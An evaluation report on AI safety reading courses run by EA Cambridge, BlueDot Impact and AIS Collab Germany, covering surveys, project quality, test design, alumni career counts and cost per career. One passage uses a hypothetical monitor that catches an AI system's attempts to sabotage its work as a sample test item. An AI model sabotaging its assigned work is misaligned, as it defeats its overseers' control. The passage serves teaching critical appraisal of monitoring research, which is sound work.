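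The evidence closest to the aims of a reading course comes from medicine. In *Self-perceived competence correlates poorly with objectively measured competence in Evidence Based Medicine*, Lai and Teng (2011) asked medical students in Malaysia, in their last six months of training, how good they were at searching for evidence and appraising it. Their answers corresponded poorly to their measured competence. Appraising a medical trial is much like judging a paper on AI safety, since both require the reader to notice what the researchers measured and whether their conclusion follows. Participants' reports that a course has made them better at this are therefore weak evidence that it has.

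Narrower questions are probably more reliable. In 2021 respondents rated the novelty of the readings at 6.89 out of 10, and most people can remember whether they have met an idea before. They also listed topics that still confused them, including mesa-optimisers, which are AI systems that come to pursue goals of their own as a result of training. People have little reason to invent confusion, so the list was a useful guide to what EA Cambridge needed to explain better. However, it would have left out topics that respondents wrongly believed they understood.

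### Project submissions and their quality

Participants have submitted more projects in each successive round for which BlueDot has published figures. In the round that began in February 2023, 17% of participants submitted one. This rose to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. The judges also thought more highly of the work: they rated 42% of submissions as high-quality in March and 56% in June. As a share of all participants, then, those with a high-quality project went from

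36% × 42% ≈ 15% in March

to

50% × 56% = 28% in June.

The increase in submissions alone accounts for six of the 13 percentage points, because 42% of 50% is 21%. This part of the rise is fairly reliable, since BlueDot can count submissions without judging them. However, Jones expected late projects to add one to three points to the March figure, which would narrow the gap slightly.

The other seven points depend on the judges, and BlueDot changed how it recruited them. It had previously used its own staff, its contacts and some of its facilitators. For the June round it advertised the job, tested applicants by having them mark a project, and gave those it accepted a set of scoring criteria. The new judges may have been more generous or stricter than the old ones. If the standard stayed the same, the improvement is impressive, because average quality would normally fall when less committed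 people are persuaded to submit.

BlueDot could settle this by giving one set of judges projects from both rounds in mixed order, without telling them which round each project came from. It would have to reformat the projects first, since many of the June projects followed a new template. Two judges should mark each project independently so that BlueDot could see how often they agreed.

Even if the June projects were better, the participants may not have become more skilled. The stable cohorts, templates, weekly goals and sample projects that may have improved attendance could have improved the projects too. Jones also mentions more explicit requirements for peer feedback, earlier publication of the marking criteria and updated readings on writing. For example, if a template has a heading for limitations, most people who use it will write about limitations and may get a better mark, but they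 might forget to next time without the template.

The templates may still have been worth introducing. A finished project gives participants something to show an employer, and one person in March was thrilled to have a first portfolio piece. But when participants use templates, a higher project score is evidence of better support and only possibly of greater skill.

Participants rarely do optional projects when organisers provide little support. The German courses received fewer than five projects in winter 2023 and two in summer 2024, from about 60 active participants each time. AIS Collab Germany now recommends making projects compulsory and offering a small incentive such as a prize.

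BlueDot has also published some of its participants' best work. It named Ivan Wiryadi's project an outstanding submission from its January 2026 project sprint. Wiryadi tested simple detectors that use a language model's internal activity to identify high-stakes conversations. Other researchers had developed the method, and Wiryadi found that the detectors still worked on conversations translated into Indonesian. On one model, their score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The project was sensible and well defined for five weeks of research.

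Such examples show what the best participants can do but not what most achieve. The same is true of BlueDot's prizes, which have included £100 for the best project on forecasting, risk analysis or strategy. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment project prize categories* says that the criteria may change and that staff will make awards at their discretion. That is fine for a prize, but winners in different rounds may have met different standards.

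### BlueDot's view of what participants gained

The share of participants with a high-quality project nearly doubled between March and June, but Jones thought their writing had improved only slightly. Jones thought their research taste, meaning the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, had improved more, though for most people only from "poor" to "okay", and credits the proposal template with much of this improvement. This is consistent with better support explaining much of the rise in high-quality projects.

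BlueDot assessed critical thinking mainly through facilitators' impressions and interviews with participants. Jones believed the discussions helped somewhat but did not train the skill very directly, and that deliberate practice (repeatedly working on a specific weakness with feedback) could help a lot.

Jones saw a motivation problem in some participants, who failed to grasp how bad a catastrophe could be or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. The second is an odd measure of motivation. Unless the interviewer asked, a participant who understood BlueDot's priorities but disagreed with them could look much like one who had misunderstood them.

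Jones had several reasons for the more favourable verdict on knowledge. Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main techniques, and Jones also saw this knowledge in the exercises, the projects and some facilitators' reports. It would be surprising if people who spent months reading about a new subject had learned nothing. But the interviewees were people who had stayed on the course, and some may have already known the techniques. The June course included comprehension questions, but participants marked their own answers, which the website sometimes cut off or lost.

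### What a before-and-after test would contain

EA Cambridge, BlueDot Impact and AIS Collab Germany do not seem to have published a test of what participants knew before and after a course. However, EA Cambridge listed a survey of participants' understanding as a possible improvement in 2021, and AIS Collab Germany now recommends quizzes or exams.

A final exam alone cannot separate what participants learned from what they already knew. Students in ML Safety Scholars mostly did well on the final exam, but Woodside reports no equivalent test at the start. Woodside also found that students who had previously taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, or joined a similar reading group, did not earn significantly better grades than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence against reading courses, because only about 18 of the 63 graduates had taken one. With so few, the analysis had a good chance of detecting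 a difference only if it was at least roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect in education. Much of the programme also covered machine learning, which reading courses mostly don't teach.

Reading a paper critically is probably the skill most worth testing, since participants will need it in almost any job in the field. ML Safety Scholars had its students practise it by summarising papers and naming a non-trivial strength and weakness of each. A test could build on that exercise by giving participants an hour to read a short, unfamiliar paper and answer five questions.

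| Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|
| What do the authors claim? | The main claim, with its conditions, in two sentences |
| What did they do? | What they measured, on which AI system, and what they compared it with |
| What is the most serious weakness? | A flaw that could change the conclusion, and how it would do so |
| What would you do next? | An experiment whose result would support or undermine the claim |
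| What follows for AI systems in use? | A conclusion no stronger than the evidence |

Suppose the paper describes a monitor that catches 95% of an AI system's attempts to sabotage its work. A weak answer to the third question is that the researchers should have tested more models, which someone could write about almost any paper. A better answer is that they never report how often the monitor raises a false alarm, which matters because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all the sabotage but be useless.

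Questions like these are harder to mark than a quiz. According to *Self-perceived competencies on evidence-based medicine in medical students and physicians*, graded tests of evidence appraisal in medicine have concentrated on basic concepts, such as how to rank different kinds of study and interpret statistics. A few such questions would be easy to add, but someone can know what a control group is and still fail to notice that a paper lacks one.

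Participants would need a different test paper after the course, and one of the two papers will probably be easier. The organiser can correct for this by giving half the participants paper A before the course and paper B after it, and the other half the reverse. Suppose that people score 50 out of 100 on A and 40 on B before the course, and that the course adds 8 points on either paper. Those who start with A go from 50 to 48 and appear to get worse, while those who start with B go from 40 to 58. The average change is (−2 + 18) ÷ 2 = 8 points, which is the true gain.

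Two people should mark each answer without knowing who wrote it or whether it came from before or after the course. Participants should take the test on a supervised call, since otherwise they could have an AI model write the answers. Even people who care about the subject may cheat. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, though the stipend had probably made it more tempting. Participants should also predict their own scores, so that the organiser can see how well they judge their own ability and how seriously to take what they say about it in surveys.

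A short residential programme would be a convenient place to test participants before and after a course. At BlueDot Impact's Context Week, 24 people spent four days in Berkeley in 2026 reading primary sources and debating them from assigned positions. Staff could have tested everyone on the first and last days. Almost nobody would have missed the second test, and participants would have had little time to learn the material elsewhere. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average gain across 24 people would have a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement but not to compare two versions of a course. With 200 people, the margin would be about 2 points. Some of any gain would still come from having taken the test before. To measure that effect, the organiser would need a group who took the test twice without taking the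 course.

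## What participants say about their career plans and the course's influence

At the end of AI safety reading courses, participants say on average that they are more likely to work in the field, and some say they would not have got involved without the course. Organisers care more about these answers than about ratings or test scores. But the answers are predictions and guesses about cause and effect from people who have just spent weeks working on a course. The published figures are consistent with either a useful effect on careers or almost no effect.

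### From 57.5% to 68.0%

After the summer 2021 round, EA Cambridge asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. Among the 83 who replied, the average rose from 57.5% to 68.0%. The organisers called this a 10% increase, meaning about 10 percentage points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. EA Cambridge published the standard deviations of the two sets of answers (25.7 and 22.3 points) but not of the changes between them. Even if each person's two answers were unrelated, the margin of error on the rise would be about 7 points either way. People who start high mostly end high, so the actual margin is smaller. However, respondents may not have reported the change accurately.

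Fewer people changed their minds about the risk itself. Of the respondents, 42% had become more concerned about AI, 5% had become less concerned and 49% reported no change.

### Asking about "before" afterwards

A *retrospective pre-test* asks people after a course for both their present view and their earlier one. EA Cambridge had a good reason to use one, because people competing for places may exaggerate their interest on the application form. Someone whose true likelihood is 50% might write 80% to get in, then honestly answer 65% at the end. Comparing those two answers would show a 15-point fall, although the person's likelihood had risen by 15 points.

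People may also judge their starting point better once they know more about the subject. An applicant might write 70% without knowing what alignment research involves, and later realise that 40% would have been more accurate. An ordinary before-and-after comparison can then understate what a programme achieved. BetterEvaluation describes a study of 307 mothers on a child abuse prevention programme where this happened.

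The drawback is that people have to remember what they used to think. They may assume that a course must have changed them, or recall a lower starting point because they want their time to have been well spent. They may also overlook a real change, because people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, according to research reviewed in *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020).

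The layout of the survey matters too. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011), in *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*, divided 139 managers on a leadership course into four groups. Some rated their present and past selves on separate forms, and others rated both side by side on one form. Half had also rated themselves before the course. The researchers asked about two skills the course taught and about how absorbing the managers found their work, which the course did not cover. The table gives the average reported gains in standard deviations.

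| Survey format | Skills taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forms, with an earlier survey | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Separate forms, no earlier survey | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| One form, no earlier survey | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| One form, with an earlier survey | 1.22 | 0.42 |

Managers who used one form reported larger gains, even on something the course didn't teach. Their ratings of their past skills also matched an earlier test less well. Each group had only 31 to 38 people, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates.

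EA Cambridge asked both questions in one survey and found a rise of about 0.44 standard deviations. That is close to the gain the managers reported on the topic their course didn't cover. A career plan differs from absorption in one's work, and perhaps some managers did return to work more enthusiastic. Still, the comparison shows that the survey format and participants' expectations could plausibly produce a rise of this size on their own.

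Hill and Betz (2005), in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest*, studied 100 parents on a family programme. They compared the ratings parents gave before the programme with those they later gave from memory, and found larger gaps on questions where one answer was socially desirable. They recommend ordinary pre-tests for measuring a programme's effects, and retrospective ones for learning how participants feel they have changed. On a course whose organisers hope participants will work on AI safety, the socially desirable answer is clearly a higher likelihood of doing so.

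Organisers can remove most of an applicant's reason to exaggerate without relying on memory. They could ask about career plans after offering places but before the first session, and promise that the answers will not affect anything. They could ask again at the end of the course, and put any question about the past on a separate form. They could also ask both times about a career that the course never mentions, to see how much stated interest in it rises.

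### Nine extra careers

Taken literally, a rise of 10.5 percentage points across 83 people means

83 × 0.105 ≈ 9

additional careers in AI safety. But the same reading of the final answers gives 83 × 0.68 ≈ 56 careers in total, which seems too many beside the 37% from the 2022 round. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but if participants overestimate their chances by a wide margin, there is little reason to trust the difference between two such estimates.

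The word "pursue" adds to the problem, because a person can pursue a career by applying for jobs and never get one. A course might well increase applications more than employment, particularly when there are few jobs, as the organisers acknowledged in 2021.

The average also doesn't show who changed. Nine people might have gone from no interest to certainty, or all 83 might have moved up by about ten points. The second pattern would be much less convincing, because a good mood after the last session could be enough to make someone write 70% instead of 60%.

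To check the accuracy of participants' percentage forecasts, an organiser would have to record them by name and look people up later. If 20 participants each gave themselves a 70% chance of working in AI safety, about 14 should end up doing so. If only seven do, the organiser has reason to discount similar answers in the next round. This would test the forecasts but would not show whether the course affected anyone's career.

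AIS Collab Germany recommends a follow-up survey after three months, which would be useful for learning whether people had kept up their interest. Measuring career changes needs a later survey because they take longer. According to Schmidt, in *Description of primary metric*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had found by 2019 that a median of two years passed between when people used its services and when it recorded a change in their plans.

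### What the facilitators expected

EA Cambridge also asked facilitators how many members of their cohort were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. The 15 of 28 facilitators who replied gave an average answer of 1.5. If that average held across all 33 cohorts, facilitators would have named about 50 of the 168 participants, or roughly 30%.

The facilitators' estimate fits the participants' own answers quite well. If those answers followed a bell curve with an average of 68% and a standard deviation of 22.3 points, about 30% of respondents would have put themselves at 80% or above. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the facilitators had mostly learned about participants' plans from the participants themselves, so their estimate is hardly independent. They were also predicting who would enter the field for any reason, so a participant who had accepted a job in AI safety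 before the first session would count towards the 1.5.

### What people think would have happened without the course

Other events can change people's career plans during a course, so their plans beforehand may differ from the plans they would have had without it. In *Thread*, a discussion started by Clifford, one participant became much more motivated to work on AI during a later round but found it hard to separate the course's influence from that of recent events. Comparing answers about "before" and "now" would attribute all of the change to the course.

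Graham and Coppock tested a way of asking people about the counterfactual. Pollsters often ask whether news has made people more or less likely to support a politician, but many respondents use the question to express how much they already support the politician. In one 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more likely to vote for Roy Moore. Graham and Coppock instead asked people for their view and then for the view they would have held without the information. The answers came much closer to the results of randomised experiments, although people were still sometimes wrong. For a reading course, the equivalent questions would be "How likely are you to work on AI safety?" and then "How likely would you be if you had not taken the course?"

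EA Cambridge asked participants how valuable their time on the course had been, and reported that they "overwhelmingly" considered it 2 to 10 times more valuable than what they would otherwise have been doing. They spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, or about 34 hours over the seven weeks of discussions. By their estimates, those hours were worth between 67 and 336 hours of the alternative.

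This range is hard to interpret because respondents had different alternatives to the course. Without it, one would have had a bit more downtime in the short run and would probably have read most of the material eventually. Another would have spent a year or two occasionally reading technical papers. Saying the course was ten times as valuable as an evening off is different from saying it was ten times as valuable as studying alone. Respondents may also have been thinking of different kinds of value, such as enjoyment, learning or their eventual effect on the world.

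AIS Collab Germany's claim is more specific. It reports that about 50% of participants in winter 2023, and about 25% in summer 2024, would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. With about 18 replies in winter and eight in summer, those shares come to very few people:

Winter 2023: 50% × 18 = 9 people

Summer 2024: 25% × 8 = 2 people

The summary of the German report uses these figures to state that 25–50% of participants would not have engaged otherwise, but about nine of the 63 active participants in winter and two of the 60 in summer said so. The apparent drop from 50% in winter to 25% in summer also means little, because the 95% confidence interval for the summer figure is about 3% to 65%, even if the people who replied were typical.

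"Engaged" is also a weak measure of the course's influence. The nine people in winter might have come across the subject a few months later, and becoming interested in it doesn't mean they will work on it. About a quarter of respondents in each round (four or five people in winter and two in summer) said they planned or wanted to explore a career related to AI safety. The organisers would most like to know how many of them would not have engaged without the course. If the two answers were unrelated, the number would be about two in winter and perhaps none in summer.

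Even when many people reply, they may not be able to judge what a programme did for them. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020) used data from a randomised experiment on a large American job-training programme. Participants' opinions of how much it had helped them were unrelated to estimates of its actual impact, but were related to how well they were doing and how much their situation had improved since before the programme. Alumni of an AI safety course will therefore tend to credit it if they have just started a job in the field, and not if they are still looking for work, whatever the course did for them.

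*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* provides some contrary evidence. McKenzie surveyed people in a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. Those who had not won were reasonably accurate in estimating the large effect that winning would have had. But people can presumably imagine what they would do with $50,000 more easily than what they would think after seven weeks of reading.

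### Turning the answers into a score

Some organisers combine such answers with their own judgement. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* describes one attempt in unusual detail. Future Academy was a six-month programme with four residential weekends, coaching and a mentored project, so its results say little about reading courses. Its formula, however, would work for any of them:

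(rating after − rating before) × share of credit

Staff rate each person's expected contribution on a scale that rises steeply. A 1 has a sustained interest but no concrete plans. A 2 might be ready for junior work within a year but could go either way. A 10 is already contributing at a junior level or has more than a 10% chance of becoming a 100, who is doing the equivalent of a moderately senior job. The top rating is 1,000, and people on a harmful path score below zero. Staff then decide how much of the change was due to the programme, partly by asking the participant. An imaginary fellow called Alice goes from 2 to 10, with a tenth of the credit going to the programme:

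(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

The rules allow only four shares of credit: 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In another example, Schmidt gives the same change a share of 0.5, which makes the score 4. Staff who thought the programme deserved a quarter of the credit would have to choose between scores of 0.8 and 4, although a quarter share would give 2.

The choice matters just as much for the whole programme. The fellows' ratings added up to 28 at the start and 79 at the end, a rise of 51 points. Impact Academy credited itself with 22.8 of those points, about 45%. The programme cost $229,726, or about $10,000 per credited point. If Impact Academy had used the same share for every fellow, the results would have been as follows.

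| Share of credit | Alice | All fellows | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | $45,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 25.5 | $9,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 51 | $4,500 |

The programme looks ten times as cost-effective in the last row as in the first, although the fellows' careers are the same in both. Multiplying EA Cambridge's nine extra careers by a share of 0.5 gives between four and five, and multiplying them by 0.1 gives about one.

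The ratings are fragile too. About four fellows account for most of the 22.8 points, because the scale jumps from 2 to 10. If staff had rated those four one step lower, at 2, the total would have fallen by 16 points to about 7, assuming half credit for each fellow. Schmidt calls the metric a best guess, and Impact Academy worried that its conclusions could easily change within six months.

Impact Academy surveyed both its fellows and some rejected applicants about their careers. Of the fellows, 92% said they had changed their career strategy in ways that would make it more impactful, as did 71% of the 14 rejected applicants who replied. The sample of rejected applicants is tiny, but the comparison makes the 92% far less impressive. Ambitious people in their twenties often revise their plans and usually believe the new plan is better.

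A commenter called Riley also objected that a careers programme, a training course and a research organisation might each report the same person as its own success. Impact Academy replied that its credit share is meant to account for this. It does so only partly, because the organisations' shares don't have to add up to one. If a person would have dropped out had either the reading course or the later fellowship been missing, both organisations could correctly claim full credit. But a funder who added the two claims together would count that person's career twice.

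### Participants who decide against the field

The 2021 participant who ruled out a career strictly in AI safety presumably lowered EA Cambridge's average. If that person's stated likelihood fell from 50% to 10%, the drop would cancel out ten-point rises from four other people. But the organisers thought many participants might do more good by working on other problems, and planned to make this clearer in the next round.

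Deciding against a career in AI safety counts as a success only if the decision was a good one. Someone who learns in seven weeks that they dislike research has avoided a career that wouldn't suit them, and employers have fewer unsuitable applications to review. But if a talented engineer leaves because of a dull cohort or weak readings, the field loses a good candidate. Another participant in Clifford's discussion had hoped for more arguments for and against AI being an existential risk, and finished with much the same opinion as before. If that person turned down a career in the field, the decision would be hard to call well informed.

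Organisers could ask people why they became less likely to pursue a career in AI safety, and find out a couple of years later what they did instead. They could also publish how many people's answers rose, fell or stayed the same. In EA Cambridge's figures, the standard deviation fell from 25.7 points in the initial answers to 22.3 in the final ones. It would have risen if the course had mostly helped undecided people make up their minds one way or the other. Probably few respondents decided firmly against AI safety, though people who had done so would also have had less reason to fill in the survey.

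## Counting alumni who later work on AI safety

The best evidence that reading courses lead to careers in AI safety comes from BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 round. Two years after the round began, a little over a third of the people offered a place were working on AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with at most 20 of those careers, a figure that depends on its staff's judgement. But the round was cheap enough that a handful of careers would probably have justified it. BlueDot's newer claim, that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, is much harder to assess.

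### From 450 applications to 123 people in the field

The round began in January 2022 with 450 applications and 342 offers. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 people offered places (5%) were already working on AI safety.

To find out what all the alumni were doing two years later, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of "AI safety-motivated work" and sent them a survey in January 2024. That May, BlueDot Impact reported that 123 people were working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

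BlueDot then sorted the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they either planned a different one or had no career plans. The other 85 had wanted to enter the field and had tentative ideas about how, but were not yet contributing.

These numbers add up only if all 18 of the original people were still in the field. If two had left, there would have been 107 newcomers to classify rather than 105. With such a small group, it is quite possible that nobody left, but staff may also have identified the 20 and got the 85 by subtraction.

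### Why BlueDot claims 20 careers and not 105

BlueDot used people's plans from January 2022 to estimate what they would have done without the course. The 20 had other plans, so BlueDot concluded that most of them would not otherwise be working on AI safety. The 85 already planned to enter the field and would presumably have done so eventually, so BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. They described the same benefits in the alumni survey.

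This is much more careful than taking credit for all 105. Still, people who apply to spend weeks studying AI safety are not typical of those with no plans to work on it. Some of the 20 had no career plans and might have become interested without the course, especially after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But applicants had a reason to exaggerate their interest, so those who expressed none were probably sincere.

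BlueDot is also inconsistent about the number. It writes in the body of its post that it believes "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, which could mean as few as 11, but it gives the figure as 20 in the conclusion.

The true number could also be higher than 20, because people with tentative plans often give them up. BlueDot does not report how many people hoped to enter the field and failed. If 200 of the 324 people not yet in the field had hoped to enter it, the 85 who succeeded would be 43% of them. With so many failures, the course could well have made the difference for some of the 85. If it did so for ten, it caused up to 30 careers.

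A survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, gives some outside support to the idea that a course can help people start working on AI safety sooner. Several of the people surveyed, who run AI safety organisations, said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented or moderately experienced person enough knowledge of AI to get hired, except in technical research jobs. They were describing more recent courses than the one in 2022.

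### Who was counted and who was missed

The denominator is the 342 people who received an offer. Some presumably declined or never turned up, but BlueDot has no attendance records from 2022 that would identify them. If 50 people never attended but entered the field at the same rate as the rest, about 18 of the 123 people BlueDot calls graduates did not take the course.

Because BlueDot counted everyone who received an offer, the 342 include people who dropped out, and it did not raise its percentage by leaving them out. Medical trial researchers likewise keep patients in the results even if they stop taking the drug, because people who stop may differ from people who continue.

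The 37% figure is slightly wrong, because 123 ÷ 342 is 36%. The published figure would be correct for any total between 329 and 336, so perhaps staff excluded a few people without mentioning it.

BlueDot staff classified their own alumni and have not published the rules they used. They also had more information in 2024, when they could search the web and read survey answers, than they had from the 2022 applications. An outsider might have been stricter about borderline cases, and rejecting one in ten of the 123 would lower the share in the field to 32%.

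AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams do research under a mentor, paid an outside firm, Arb Research, to assess it. Holton and Yagudin (2024) declare in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that both of the firm's directors were alumni of the camp and that the camp's organisers could comment before publication. In a field this small, it is hard to find an assessor with no connection to the programme. BlueDot could get most of the benefit of independent assessment by having two people classify each profile independently, and by mixing in profiles of people who never took the course so that the classifiers do not know who did.

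BlueDot also does not report how many alumni answered the survey or how many it found online. *Graduate First Destination Outcomes*, from Providence College in the US, gives both figures for the college's recent postgraduates. The college had reliable information on 192 of 294 people, 66 from a survey and 126 from LinkedIn or other sources. It calls the resulting 65% its "knowledge rate". Its headline result, that 98% were working or studying, appears to leave out everyone it could not trace. If BlueDot had traced 65% of its 342 people and left out the rest, its 123 would have been 55% of those counted.

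Instead, BlueDot effectively counted everyone it could not trace as working outside AI safety. This cautious choice probably makes the 123 too low. Some alumni have no public profile, and some government employees do not describe their work online. If staff had no information on 60 people and a fifth of them were in the field, the true total would be 135, or 39%. 80,000 Hours found that career changes took a median of two years to show up, which suggests that a count after two years could also miss many alumni who entered the field later.

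Errors of this size in either direction would leave the share between about 30% and 40%. The missing response rate is a bigger problem for the claims about the 20 and the 85, because a LinkedIn profile can show that someone works in AI safety, but BlueDot needed the survey to find out whether the course helped. Generation, a job-training charity, puts a lot of effort into tracking its alumni. But its *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose* reports that the share of contacted alumni who complete its surveys falls from over 93% in the first year to 73% after one to two years, and to about 55% after that. MATS, the research fellowship, got replies from 46% of its alumni. If half of the 85 replied to BlueDot, it has no direct evidence that the course sped up the other half.

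### A field that was growing anyway

There were many more AI safety jobs in 2024 than in 2022. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which implies growth of around 40% a year. Some of that growth comes from better counting, because the later estimate includes more organisations.

Working backwards from the 2025 total gives another estimate of the growth. In the same analysis, technical jobs grew 21% a year over the long run and other jobs grew about 30%, which would mean about 570 people in 2022 and 880 in 2024. By either method, the field gained 300 to 400 people in those two years.

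BlueDot's 105 newcomers would then make up between a quarter and a third of the whole field's growth, a remarkable share for one round of one course. The course was well known among people who wanted to work on AI safety, so its participants may have taken many of the new jobs. But BlueDot may also have counted kinds of work that the field estimate leaves out. The estimate is also rough, because its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work and then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter noticed that each update had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher. With that correction, the 105 would be about 14% to 22% of the growth.

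Growth on this scale makes it harder to tell what effect the course had. By 2024 there were perhaps one and a half to two times as many jobs in the field as in January 2022, so a participant who wanted one had a better chance of getting it whether or not they had taken the course. But subtracting all of the growth from BlueDot's result would be wrong, because organisations can only expand if they find people to hire, and the course may have supplied some of those people.

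### What counts as AI safety work

Counting these alumni is difficult partly because people use at least three rules for deciding who works on AI safety. An evaluator can go by a person's reasons for taking the job, their employer, or their daily work. The table applies each rule to four invented alumni.

| Alumnus | Reason | Employer | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests models for dangerous abilities at the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
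| Joined Anthropic to make AI safer, and trains its more capable models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps the accounts at an AI safety charity, and took the job for the salary | No | Yes | No |
| Studies why models fail on unusual inputs, out of curiosity, at a university | No | No | Yes |

Only the first person counts under all three rules. If most of a course's alumni resembled the second person, the course would look excellent under the first two rules and useless under the third.

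BlueDot's 2024 search for "AI safety-motivated work" seems closest to the first rule, although staff usually had to infer people's motives from their online posts. The field growth analysis is closer to the last. It counts members of teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and leaves out people who do this work only occasionally. One reader was surprised at how few people it counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

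BlueDot Impact has also counted alumni by employer, reporting in a profile on a recruitment site that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK institute. That may well be accurate, but the total would include salespeople, as well as engineers who make the models more powerful. Some people in AI safety think those engineers make the problem worse.

Jobs in training and recruitment raise a different problem. By 2024 BlueDot employed Teaching Fellows, who led discussions and could work up to full time. An alumnus who became one was arguably working on AI safety, but only by helping to train more alumni. If BlueDot counted its own staff as successes, it could improve its reported results by hiring alumni. It should at least report these people separately, along with people on short fellowships and people still studying.

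BlueDot Impact has not always kept to its own description of the 123 alumni, either. Its *Case for support 2024 2026*, which asked donors for $5 million, describes them as people who "work in impactful AI safety roles". The follow-up had estimated who was working on AI safety and whether they did so roughly full-time, but nobody had assessed their impact.

### The cost of a career change

BlueDot puts the cost of the 2022 round at about £440 per student. For 342 students, that comes to

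342 × £440 ≈ £150,000.

The total would be a bit lower if BlueDot counted only people who took up their places. The value a funder got for its money depends on how many people work on AI safety because of the course.

| Careers caused by the course | Share of the 342 | Cost per career |
|---|---|---|
| 105 (everyone who entered the field) | 31% | £1,400 |
| 20 (BlueDot's conclusion) | 6% | £7,500 |
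| 11 (the lowest reading of "most of the 20") | 3% | £13,700 |
| 5 | 1.5% | £30,100 |

Even BlueDot does not believe the first row, which assumes that none of the 105 would have entered the field without the course.

These costs exclude participants' time. If all 342 had spent 34 hours, the 2021 average, then valuing their time at £20 an hour would add about £230,000 and raise the cost of each of BlueDot's 20 careers to around £19,000. A funder who pays only for the course can ignore this, though participants still gave up the time.

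The table also leaves out the benefit of helping the 85 enter the field sooner. Counting years of work is one way to include it. The next table assumes that each career the course caused lasts ten years, and varies how much time the course saved the 85.

| Careers caused | Time saved for each of the 85 | Years of work gained | Cost per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 year | 285 | £530 |
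| 20 | 1 month | 207 | £730 |
| 5 | 1 year | 135 | £1,100 |
| 5 | 1 month | 57 | £2,600 |
| 0 | 1 month | 7 | £21,000 |

A year each is probably too generous. In a MATS alumni survey quoted in the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 10% of alumni said the fellowship had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If 10% of the 85 had gained about nine months and 14% about three and a half months, the total would be about ten years of work, or six weeks each on average. Publishing sooner is not the same as getting a job sooner, but MATS is also far more intensive than a reading course.

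The result also depends on the ten-year assumption. A MATS commenter in the same discussion expects AGI within a few years. On that view, early work is worth much more than late work, and 20 careers might amount to only 100 useful years. Starting 85 people a year sooner would then be nearly as valuable as the 20 extra careers.

Almost all of these figures are small compared with the cost of employing someone for a year. BlueDot's grants for career changers now range from $20,000 to $200,000, and the whole 2022 round cost roughly as much as one $200,000 grant. A funder who thinks such grants are good value should also think the round was, even if it led only a few people to work on AI safety. This argument fails if the course led no one into the field, or if the work its alumni do is useless.

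BlueDot's spending per student reached £1,200 in 2023, and it expected to reduce this to £550 in 2024. At £1,200 per student, a round that did as well as the 2022 one, with 20 careers, would cost about £20,500 per career. A current estimate would also have to include the $12.6 million BlueDot has awarded in grants, or about $1,260 for every person it has trained, although some of that money went to biosecurity.

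### A quarter of graduates within six months

BlueDot Impact does not seem to have published a definition, denominator or method for its claim that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course".

A rough calculation suggests that the 25% cannot be the share of all BlueDot alumni who work full-time in AI safety. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni is 2,500 people. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, now chief executive of BlueDot Impact, estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. If the 25% covered all alumni, and every impactful role were a full-time job in AI safety, BlueDot's alumni would make up roughly the entire field.

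BlueDot may have based the percentage on a smaller group, such as people who earned a certificate in recent rounds. Some alumni also finished too recently for a six-month follow-up. "Impactful roles" could include biosecurity jobs, part-time work, fellowships or projects that BlueDot funds itself. BlueDot gave one person $8,000 to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. That person may be doing valuable work, but readers would probably assume the 25% refers to people with job offers.

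BlueDot Impact has made similar claims before. In a 2025 job advert, it said that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained, or 20%, were in "high-impact jobs". Its *Startup studio*, which describes a scheme for founding new organisations, gives an earlier estimate of about 2,000 people working full-time on AI safety. The 1,000 graduates would equal half that number.

The 25% is also hard to compare with the 2022 result, when the share of people in the field rose by 31 percentage points in two years. Careers appear to change much faster now, which may be because BlueDot Impact's courses have improved and there are more jobs. But BlueDot has also become more selective. It offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022, whereas by April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of those who applied for its introductory course. It also advised people to ask themselves before applying,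 "Will I act on this fully within six months?" Anyone who can honestly answer yes is already more likely to have a new job six months later.

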